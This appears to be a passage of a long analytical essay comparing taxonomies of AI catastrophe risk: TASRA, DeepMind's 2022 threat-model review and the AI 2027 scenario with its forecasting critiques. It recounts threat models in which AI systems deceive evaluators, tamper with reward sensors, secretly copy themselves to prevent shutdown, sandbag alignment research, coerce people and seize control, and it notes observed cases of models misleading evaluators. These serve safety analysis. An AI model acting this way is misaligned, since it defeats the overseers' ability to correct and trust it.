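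Everyone in the sample already worked on these risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. According to the paper, there was still no data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

### Sorting by who is responsible

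In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted harms to society by what the creators of an AI technology knew and intended, using a chain of yes-or-no questions. Is there a unified group, such as a company, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If so, did it expect a major effect on society? Did it expect a substantial risk? Did it intend harm? If it did, was it acting for a state? Each answer either assigns the case to a type or leads to the next question.

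| Type | Where responsibility lies | Accompanying story |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group created the technology | Employers reject people whom an algorithm expects to be arrested, and unemployment then makes their arrest more likely; the production web |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect | Artificial hate speech, written to test a filter, leaks online; a popular chatbot encourages groups of friends to leave their jobs or studies |
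| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a large effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns that users accept more suggestions when it makes them anxious; a treaty mediator makes governments depend on it |
| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators foresaw harm but did not intend it | A company's automated tests win users by creating problems that only its products solve |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Non-state creators intended harm | None; an example is delivery drones adapted to carry explosives |
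| 6. State weaponization | A state intended harm | None; an example is armed drones that kill on a mass scale |

Critch and Russell gave no stories for criminals because such uses are easy to imagine, and they discussed weapons of war in general terms.

They call the scheme exhaustive because every question covers both possible answers, so any harm must fall into one of the six types. Safety engineers use the same principle in fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through its possible causes. They argue that an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy was not exhaustive because it assumed that a system's creators share a single intention. Type 1 covers cases where the creators don't, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that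 damage.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but teach us nothing. A useful taxonomy has to reveal new risks or suggest ways to prevent them. Theirs draws attention to harms that no single actor causes, which most research on a lone misaligned system had neglected.

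However, this classification depends little on how the AI causes harm. Suppose a company builds a superintelligent system that escapes and kills everyone. This is Type 3 if the company expected the system to be safe, which puts it in the same group as the email assistant that makes people anxious. It is Type 4 if the company knew about the danger and went ahead, although the machine may have behaved identically. An investigator could classify the case correctly from the company's internal memos without learning anything about the AI.

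An exhaustive taxonomy can also sort scenarios by technical cause. Critch and Russell could divide every type again by asking whether the system was seeking power, and each case would still have a place. They chose questions about accountability because the answers show where governments should look and whom they might regulate. They do discuss technical causes within particular types. Under Type 3, for example, they explain that a system rewarded for attracting users might create problems that make people rely on it more.

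*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It comes closer to sorting by mechanism, because it classifies these events by who, if anyone, intends the killing. The five categories are unintentional events and events intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. An event that fits more than one category goes into the first that applies, in that order. In the example of intent by AI, a social media system whose goal is to survive bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more general AI for it, and the two systems then take control of the internet.

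Including AI as a possible culprit brings back a problem the original scheme avoided, because we now have to know what the machines intend. In the unintentional story, robots gradually replace people as workers, consumers and voters, and solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable. Most of the remaining people starve. The machines also kill violent protesters "as pests", which looks intentional, but the story still counts as unintentional because those killings don't cause the wider starvation. If the machines had destroyed the farms to put down the protest, the story would belong in another category, even though its ending would be almost the same.

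### The production web under both schemes

The production web shows what each scheme can miss. Under Clarke and Martin's scheme, we have to say how quickly the firms develop, how many there are and what they are trying to achieve. Under TASRA, the case is Type 1 once we find that no unified group is accountable for the technology, whatever the firms' goals are. When Critch and Russell retold the story, they changed the objective from roughly maximizing production to a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status learned from human business leaders, but the type stayed the same. So TASRA can classify the story even though Christiano's question about the shareholders remains unresolved.

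Critch would reply that the cause is competitive pressure, not the firms' individual goals. He told the story several times with different details. In one version software replaces managers before engineers, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending is always the same because the pressure continues whoever carries out each step. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process and compared it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off usually rejoins the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea and comments as tkgilbert, emphasized roles and market structure, such as monopolies, unions and regulators, more than what particular firms do.

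Clarke and Martin recorded competitive pressure, but not as one of the three variables they used to tell the stories apart. Their table therefore makes the production web look mainly like a problem of badly chosen objectives, whereas TASRA makes it look mainly like a problem of regulation. Critch and Russell recommend treating algorithms somewhat like food and drugs, and having some institution check whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy.

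The choice matters because the two men disagree about what would prevent the catastrophe. Christiano thought that solving intent alignment would be enough to avoid this particular story. Critch thought that aligning individual systems would be valuable but not enough without weaker competitive pressure and better cooperation. Neither taxonomy can settle this, though Clarke and Martin's at least requires an answer to the question on which it depends. (The mechanisms of lock-in that Clarke had listed a year earlier bear on it too, since competition and dependence are both among them.)

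More recent taxonomies grade loss of control by how serious it is. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, then distinguished three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm.

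On such a scale, the production web and Christiano's later story would presumably both end at the top, regardless of what caused them or who was responsible. But a scale can track a story as it gets worse, which would help a government decide when to act. Neither of the older schemes does this, because each gives a story one fixed place.

The production web is harder to fit to the definitions used in some of this work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) similarly describes models that depart from their authorized limits until a human operator can no longer prevent the results. Critch's story may include no such model or operator. Every firm's software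 could stay within the limits its owners set while the web as a whole moved beyond anyone's control, and an emergency team that monitored models one at a time could miss the loss of control.

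## The DeepMind safety team's review of threat models

In November 2022, eight members of DeepMind's AGI safety team, including Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, published two posts on AI threat models. They wanted a classification that would help them decide what to work on. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes ten threat models and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorts the ten into a table and adds a threat model that the team members agreed on.

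The team's purpose affected its verdicts. For example, it faulted Carlsmith's six-premise argument for lacking a development model, since it is hard to think of concrete research questions about a system without knowing how people will build it. Michael Cohen, lead author of another of the ten works, objected to a similar criticism in the comments. He considered it a strength that his argument would hold whatever learning method future systems used to draw inferences. A team member replied that this generality was a strength but also a weakness, because it gives researchers less help in choosing projects.

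### The works under review

The ten models include both parts of Christiano's story, which the team treated separately, as well as Critch's production web and Carlsmith's argument. The other six are mostly about how training could produce a dangerous system.

Shah had complained in 2021 that there were no compelling threat models with both a development model and a risk model, and the review contains his own attempt at one. His model is based on a crude search that starts with a random neural network and tries small random changes an enormous number of times, keeping each change that makes the network better at some difficult task. Shah claims that any method that produces AGI will have roughly the same safety properties as this search. He expects the search to find programs that approximate consequentialist reasoning, which means predicting the results of many plans, scoring them on some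 metric and carrying out the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the metric is the number of paperclips. Printing gibberish forever produces no extra paperclips. Spending the designers' money produces about a million before they notice and switch the system off. If the system obeys people while secretly looking for a way to hack into other data centres, copy itself and prevent a shutdown, it produces an astronomical number, so it chooses that plan. The team liked that this model covers many routes to AGI. But the last plan is much more complicated than the others, so a real system might be less likely to think of it.

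Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told a more concrete story. A company racing its competitors trains a model called Alex on many tasks with human feedback, and takes only obvious precautions. Alex becomes a creative planner, works out that it is a model in training, and earns more reward by deceiving its evaluators than by being honest. Later, many copies of Alex automate scientific research, human control weakens, and Alex has a reason to take power. Richard Ngo's account is similar. He expects training to reinforce honesty, but also sounding persuasive and acquiring resources, because all of these work in many situations. People can correct the last two only until the system understands its training well enough to hide them.

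Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, considered three kinds of model that behave identically in training. One shares its designers' goals, another defers to whatever they want, and a third, the deceptive model, behaves well only so that they won't change it. He thought training was more likely to produce the deceptive model, which can have any simple long-term goal, than a model that accurately understands what people want. Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn," in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to fields such as physics and bioengineering while the methods that kept its goals aligned stop working. The team noted that Soares gave little direct argument for this beyond an analogy with humans, who came to understand what evolution had selected them for but didn't adopt it as their goal.

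Cohen and his colleagues considered an agent that receives a reward for keeping a room at a certain temperature. The agent sees only the reading from a sensor, so it can't tell at first whether the reward is for the temperature or for the number on the sensor. A sufficiently advanced agent could experiment to find out. Cohen argued that it would then tamper with the sensor and keep finding uses for more energy to protect its control of the reward, which would leave less energy for people.

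### Two technical causes and two paths

The team classified each threat model by its technical cause and its path to catastrophe. It recognised two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. These resemble Clarke and Martin's outer and inner failures, but the team defined them by the feedback a system actually received.

A failure counts as specification gaming if developers gave bad feedback on the training data. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that "a competent, well-motivated AI" would choose, whatever the system's reasons for producing them. If a scheming system gives a helpful answer to gain its developers' trust, rewarding that answer is still good feedback, because a well-motivated system would have given it too.

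In goal misgeneralization, a system in an unfamiliar situation remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignored the coin once researchers moved it from the end of the level. Its training feedback was all correct, because an agent pursuing the coin would also have run to the end of the training levels.

The team acknowledged a drawback in its definition of specification gaming. Suppose one of the thousands of CoinRun training levels had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the end without the coin. The agent's later failure to pursue the coin would then count as specification gaming, even though that one level probably made no difference to what the agent learned. A single failure can also result from both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

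The two paths are misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of multiple systems. A misaligned power-seeking system acquires power because power helps it achieve a goal its designers did not intend. A story belongs on the interaction path only if the harm comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop or replace. Having many AI systems in the story is not enough, since the team expected many systems in every realistic scenario.

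The team left out catastrophes caused mainly by people's poor decisions about how to use AI. One commenter pointed out that this excluded a huge number of possible failures before the analysis began. (The company's later safety plan, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also covers deliberate misuse.)

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
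|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen | Carlsmith, Christiano's Part II, Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of multiple systems | Critch, Christiano's Part I | ? | ? |

### The empty cells

The question marks indicate combinations the team did not find in the literature. The team suggested that someone write threat models for these combinations, and acknowledged that it had not analysed the interaction path much.

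Suppose, for example, that every bank uses trading agents that learned good behaviour in calm markets. In a crisis, each agent competently pursues something slightly different from what its bank intended. No agent is trying to gain power, but each one's trades move the market further from the conditions the others learned in, and the economy depends on the agents too much for anyone to switch them off.

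The cascade of failures in Part II resembles this because each failure pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. The team put Part II in the other row because it took "failure" to mean that a system intentionally does something people don't want. That is a fair reading of the influence-seekers, but Christiano also wrote in *What failure looks like* that many things would break in unfamiliar conditions, "not just ML". Part of the gap in the literature may therefore exist because the team put each story in only one cell.

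In his later talk on takeover, Christiano again combined elements of both rows. He accepted that an AI system might scheme to outmanoeuvre people, but thought that in the most likely scenarios very few humans would understand the most important domains.

### Classifying Part I

We can start classifying Part I by looking for bad feedback. Imagine a police system whose developers reward it whenever complaints fall. A well-motivated system would not suppress complaints, so if suppressing them earns a reward in training, the feedback is bad and the failure is specification gaming. The most helpful evidence for Part I is Christiano's description of manipulation and deception as "continuously improving by trial and error", which implies that the systems keep learning from feedback that rewards manipulation.

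Without that phrase, the answer could be different. Suppose the developers train the system in a city where only honest policing reduces complaints, give it only good feedback, and then stop training it. If it begins suppressing complaints after it moves to another city, it has misgeneralized its goal, even though a resident would see the same behaviour in both cases.

Otherwise, the systems in Part I keep pursuing the metrics people chose for them, so specification gaming is enough to explain what goes wrong without invoking goal misgeneralization.

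The path is harder to determine. Christiano wrote that the collective optimization of "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" opposes large attempts at reform. The millions of optimizers suggest an interaction between systems, but their opposition to reform suggests power-seeking. The team called the post somewhat ambiguous and noted that Christiano's later comments implied power-seeking. It still analysed a version without power-seeking, because that version differs most from the other models and because many people think of Part I that way.

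So the table contains a popular reading of Part I, and Christiano's own version would go in the cell with Cohen's paper. The team's choice to remove power-seeking also affected its assessment. One weakness it listed was that, without an adversary or power-seeking, it is less believable that people would be unable to fix the problems. That is a fair criticism of the version in the table.

Much of Part I has no effect on its classification. Christiano's story would stay in the same cell if people did not get richer for a while, if states that slowed down did not fall behind their rivals, or if everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. But these details help explain why people fail to take back influence, the second half of Clarke's fifth claim. In the team's scheme, any story on the interaction path already involves systems that people can't easily stop, but the label doesn't record how that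 situation came about.

The boundary between the two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, is also unclear in Cohen's paper. As long as the sensor works and the agent leaves it alone, the agent is rewarded for keeping the room at the right temperature, so the feedback is good. The failure is goal misgeneralization if the agent first tampers with the sensor after training, and specification gaming if it tampers during training and is rewarded for it. Cohen wrote in the comments that his discussion of what the agent takes its reward to be for was "fundamentally about" how goals generalize. His paper, the only work in the upper left cell, could therefore move to another column, depending on when training ends.

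### The consensus threat model

The team members then asked themselves which threat model would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. Their answer, which they presented as bullet points, went roughly as follows:

1. Developers scale up foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data, and fine-tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They need few further fundamental innovations to reach AGI.
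2. This produces a misaligned consequentialist, a system that chooses plans by how well they score on a metric its developers did not intend. It seeks power. The overall risk comes from both technical causes, but goal misgeneralization is mostly responsible for the system's misalignment.
3. Developers don't catch the problem because the system pretends to share their goals, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is too difficult to expose it.
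4. Important people do not understand the danger, so society responds inadequately to warning signs such as deception and strategic planning in earlier systems.

The team suspected that the consequentialist might arise mainly during fine-tuning, because planning is more useful for fine-tuning tasks than for the prediction tasks in initial training. It also thought that giving a system a scratchpad to store and work on its plans might speed this up. Team members disagreed on some details.

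The consensus model is close to Part II, but it fills in the development model that Christiano had deliberately kept thin and omits his ending. It doesn't include a war or cyberattack that sets off a general breakdown, or an account of how the system takes control once everyone has failed to stop it. The team wanted enough detail to be useful, but not so much that it would distract readers or make the model more likely to be wrong.

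The model also has no probability attached. The question was conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could give the same answer. The most likely explanation can also have less than a 50% chance of being right, for example if it has a 30% chance and four others share the remaining 70%.

In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna separately estimated about a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next 15 years. She named misaligned power-seeking as her central threat model. She based about 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples. One of her main uncertainties was how goal-directed AI systems would be.

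### Whether the model assumes too much

One commenter was surprised that the team thought a scheming consequentialist was the most likely cause. Training with human feedback already rewards answers that mislead the people judging them, so a system could learn to deceive without planning long-term or seeking power. The commenter thought that ordinary examples of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization led more naturally to Part I, and that a story with fewer assumptions should be more probable.

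One of the authors replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is useless to researchers. A good detail should lower the story's probability only a little and suggest a way to attack the problem. The author guessed that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception with a probability of about 95%, or odds of 20 to 1. An AI system that deliberately deceives people must in some sense know that it is doing something its designers didn't intend. Researchers could then try to extract that knowledge, which might be easier than teaching a machine all of human values.

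The commenter doubted that the deception would be so explicit. People often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and training could give an AI system misleading habits without any thought of misleading anyone. A tool that looks for thoughts about deception might miss these habits. The author found this plausible but still expected the system to compute some kind of reason for preferring the deceptive action, and hoped researchers could find that reason.

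Later evidence supports part of the commenter's case. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a language model learned to fool its judge because the judge rewarded it for doing so, and a hidden plan isn't needed to explain this. But another reader had asked how deception alone would end in catastrophe. A language model that misleads everyone it talks to could do a lot of harm without working towards any particular outcome.

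The commenter answered that companies would put AI in charge of much of the economy because it was profitable. Competition would then favour systems that deceived people in ways that gained power, whether or not any system intended this. This story doesn't fit easily into either row of the table. The systems accumulate power, but because the market selects for it, not as a means to some unintended goal.

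### Whether the causes are too coarse

Another commenter questioned whether perfectly good feedback was possible, because people judge an AI system through cameras, reports and other observations that a capable system could fake. An author agreed that a process that rewards only good behaviour in every possible situation was too much to ask for. The team's definition required only that feedback be good on the data developers actually used.

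Even with such a definition, researchers may not agree on how to classify a failure. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), Krakovna's collection of the team's posts, includes one by Shah arguing that sorting failures into "outer" and "inner" misalignment is often confused. He had given more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz with two scenarios, the second of which was the first with more information added. A majority thought the first was an outer failure, but almost all of them thought the second was an inner failure. At least some of them must have treated missing information as evidence for a particular cause.

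In 2023 an intern at EffiSciences made a cheat sheet of the same threat models because the team's categories of technical causes seemed too coarse for some of them. The cheat sheet covers many more features, including the social causes of each catastrophe, the system's agency and how the system becomes powerful. The intern also thought Cohen's scenario looked more like goal misgeneralization than specification gaming.

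The cheat sheet sorts the stories into three groups. In some, social pressures prevent people from dealing with dangers they might otherwise manage. In others, intelligence has some hidden property that makes it deadly regardless of the circumstances. The rest describe where current methods will lead if people do nothing. The intern had expected to worry mainly about technical problems, but found that most of the models also assumed a social failure, and that competitive pressure was the most commonly cited cause. DeepMind's table has nowhere to record that pattern. But the intern warned that the entries were partly personal judgements and that the original authors had not approved them.

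### How much the researchers agreed

Five of the ten threat models are in the same cell of the table, as is the consensus model. The DeepMind team took this as a sign that alignment researchers may agree more than it seems from their arguments, although they still disagree about how hard the alignment problem is and what would count as a solution.

Some of this agreement arises because the categories are broad. If people give 100,000 pieces of feedback in training, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that they make no mistakes is about 1 in 22,000. Read strictly, the definition therefore counts almost any failure of a system trained on human feedback as specification gaming. The team avoided putting everything in one column by asking whether a threat model "substantially" involved each cause, but this test relied on their judgement, not on the definition.

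The five models also weren't independent opinions. The team thought Carlsmith's argument covered many of the others and that Cotra's story possibly made Ngo's redundant, and Shah was a member of the team. The review also left out misuse and other human errors, so it could not show whether researchers considered misaligned AI a greater danger than those. In the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, respondents could also choose war or misuse, and they spread their probabilities widely.

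Researchers can also agree on a mechanism but disagree widely about how likely it is. Krakovna later decided that the sharp left turn is a special case of the consensus model that adds the claims that abilities generalize suddenly and that existing alignment techniques stop working. If so, the consensus model is broad enough to include the views of both Carlsmith, who put the risk at about 5% in 2021, and Soares, who put it above 77%.

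Still, some of the agreement is real. All five models include a system that learns an unintended goal and seeks power to achieve it, although not every threat model needs one. Critch's production web and the popular version of Part I don't. Researchers who accept this mechanism have a reason to look for hidden goals in AI systems, even if they disagree about how likely it is. A later post in the team's collection is about evaluating and monitoring AI systems for scheming.

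### Krakovna's reassessment and later evidence

Krakovna looked back at the posts for LessWrong's review of 2022, which ended in early 2024. She still endorsed the classification and the consensus model, and used the shared mechanism in her talks. But she was unsure whether deceptive alignment would arise in large language models, because it might require them to be more goal-directed than they were. She wrote that the best language models seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability".

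The threat model she most wanted to add was another by Soares, in which avoiding deception is hard to separate from being generally capable. She would probably have classed it as specification gaming, since people might not be able to tell deceptive behaviour from honest behaviour and so might reward both. But it could also be goal misgeneralization if the concept of "not deceiving people" is too incoherent for a system to extend to new situations.

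The consensus development model has remained largely accurate since then. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are still foundation models that companies improve with reinforcement learning, though much of this training now rewards success at tasks a computer can check, such as programming, rather than human approval. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, much as the team imagined with its scratchpad. People can inspect this reasoning, but it is an imperfect guide to how the system reached its answer.

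Krakovna's observation about language models is less accurate now that they plan and carry out long tasks as agents. But pursuing an assigned task over many steps is different from having a lasting goal that conflicts with that task. The team's second step requires such a goal, so better planning alone doesn't confirm that step.

Evidence for deception has also become stronger. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* called the evidence for extreme forms of misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". Since then, researchers have observed models misleading evaluators and behaving differently when they seem to recognise a test. A 2025 revision of Ngo's paper added more direct observations of the properties it warns about. But many experiments put models in unusual situations designed to elicit deception. They are better evidence that models can deceive strategically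 than that ordinary training gives them hidden goals.

Specification gaming is now common enough that developers treat it as a practical problem, but outsiders often can't tell whether it caused a particular incident. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed unauthorised bots on Wikimedia's sites that had edited wikis, tried to exploit a public note-taking tool and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. His best guess was that most of this activity came from AI agents being trained for research tasks. Even if he is right, we can't classify the behaviour under DeepMind's scheme without knowing which of these actions the training rewarded.

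The team's prediction that important people wouldn't understand the danger now looks too simple. By the time of her reassessment, Krakovna had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, after a year in which many people endorsed concerns about AI risk and governance advanced. Governments and AI companies now discuss deception and loss of control openly, yet the companies continue to race each other. If society's response to the warning signs is inadequate, competition, which the consensus model omits, may be a bigger reason than ignorance.

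## AI 2027, a story published with a forecasting model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a failure story with a date for almost every event. The story starts in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, mostly month by month. Five supplements explain its forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

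In the story, OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, Agent-3 takes over all the coding in March, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has acquired goals of its own, and it quietly sabotages some of the alignment research it is supposed to do. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 was doing those tasks badly on purpose. OpenBrain's alignment researchers describe this and other warning signs in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

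The story has two endings, which Eli Lifland, a co-author, summarized in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026). In the race ending, the committee carries on, and the AI systems build successors that share their goals, spread through companies and government, and run an economy of robots. American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, negotiate a sham peace deal, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and people stay in control. The race ending is close to a version of Part II that Christiano described in 2019, in which very fast progress moves his story inside one laboratory.

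Lifland told AXRP that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. A story made of the most likely event for each month would have been too normal. If there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens, the best guess for any one month is that nothing strange happens, but over 30 months there is a 60% chance of at least one such event.

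AI 2027 uses numerical models to estimate when AI could automate coding and research, and how much this would speed up further progress. It uses prose arguments to explain which goals the systems acquire and why they turn on people.

### From task length to a date

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extends METR's trend in time horizons to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is a system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

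Jurkovic and Lifland started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their central estimate was that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and faster recent trends. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 1.5 months of working time, while Lifland's was 10 years.

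They also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay the same, a 10% chance that it would lengthen, and a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which would make growth faster than exponential. One reason to expect shorter doubling times is that someone who can complete a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project.

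If doubling times keep shrinking like this, the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4, the third 4.86, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. Ten doublings take 39 months and 20 take 53, so all the remaining doublings fit into the last seven months.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the series ends after 45 months. If it starts in March 2025, it ends in December 2028. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two forecasters' requirements.

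| Required time horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. This makes a difference of more than two years on the first curve but only eight months on the second.

Lifland and Jurkovic then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew most of these quantities at random from ranges they considered plausible and calculated when a superhuman coder would arrive. It added time for making the system fast and cheap, subtracted time because companies have better models than they release, and assumed that progress would speed up as AI began to help with research. The median date was 2027 with either forecaster's inputs, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039.

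Lifland put more weight on a second model. It starts from the point when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then adds the estimated months needed to gain each ability AI would still lack. Many of these estimates are guesses. Lifland's central guess was that AI would need six months to learn to work without ready-made feedback, with a range of 0.8 to 45 months. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch guessed 18 months. The model gave a median of 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

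Lifland allowed for factors outside both models and arrived at his own median of 2030. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date was more likely than not.

The AI Futures Project estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone after the superhuman coder on their own, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up their work. If people alone would need five years and AI made progress ten times as fast, the step would take six months. In the story, AI becomes much better than the best humans at every cognitive task in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. The authors thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than they described.

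### The critique of the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the timelines model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal (2025) pointed out that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason for choosing theirs. Their curve always reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting time horizon. For 2030, which is after that point, the formula gives a complex number.

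A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, and its median was 2035. Starting 60 billion times lower adds 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years with a constant doubling time, but on the accelerating curve they delay Lifland's 10-year horizon by only eight months.

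On the accelerating curve, METR's measurement of what AI can currently do has little effect on the date. The date depends mostly on the first doubling time, which the data constrain loosely, and on the 10% reduction, which was a judgement that the original simulation held fixed.

titotal was not persuaded by the arguments for acceleration either. METR had found faster doubling since 2024, but this could be a temporary gain, and many other curves would fit it. Longer tasks might also be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer worked examples of them. Another argument pointed the wrong way. Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, which makes progress look faster than it really is. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

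In an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland answers the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of acceleration. This is reasonable, but it means the curve is missing a connection between the data and the predicted date, which the forecaster has to add by hand.

Lifland had already revised the model in May, after suggestions from another reader. The new version varied the 10% and made acceleration more likely as time horizons grew. The median of the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research caused most of the delay, adding 13 months on its own. In December 2025 the authors also disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In their example, progress halfway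 to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times the normal rate, but the code made it 3.06 times. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged that some of titotal's points had been useful in building a replacement. The project still thought publishing a flawed model was better than publishing none, because other people could then see its reasoning and criticize it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a model should match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too much. But a close match would not have determined the shape of the curve, because curves that agree up to 2025 can reach a given horizon years apart.

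### Later forecasts and a scorecard

The replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed less help from AI before then. Lifland later told AXRP that he gave a 90% chance to the time horizon growing faster than exponentially, twice his original figure. But the new model measures this growth against the computing power and better algorithms that go into AI rather than calendar time, so the time horizon grows more slowly if investment slows. He still found it very hard to set the shape of the curve, and relied mainly on his intuitions about how much harder one task length is than another.

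The forecasts then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their method had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagreed strongly about how fast growth would accelerate. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

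By then, the idea of acceleration had some outside support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judged that progress was already well into the faster-than-exponential range for some software tasks with easily checked results. This supports the guess in AI 2027 about the direction of the change for one kind of work, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time.

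On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, they calculated, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now thought an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The story's date for it is August 2027. The new forecasts depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

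In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on pace. At the 65% pace, the story's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

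One of the misses was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems. In the story, the best score reached 85% by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found actual progress surprisingly slow. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the authors suggested that the grade might be too harsh in one respect, because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, which made the later improvement look smaller than it was.

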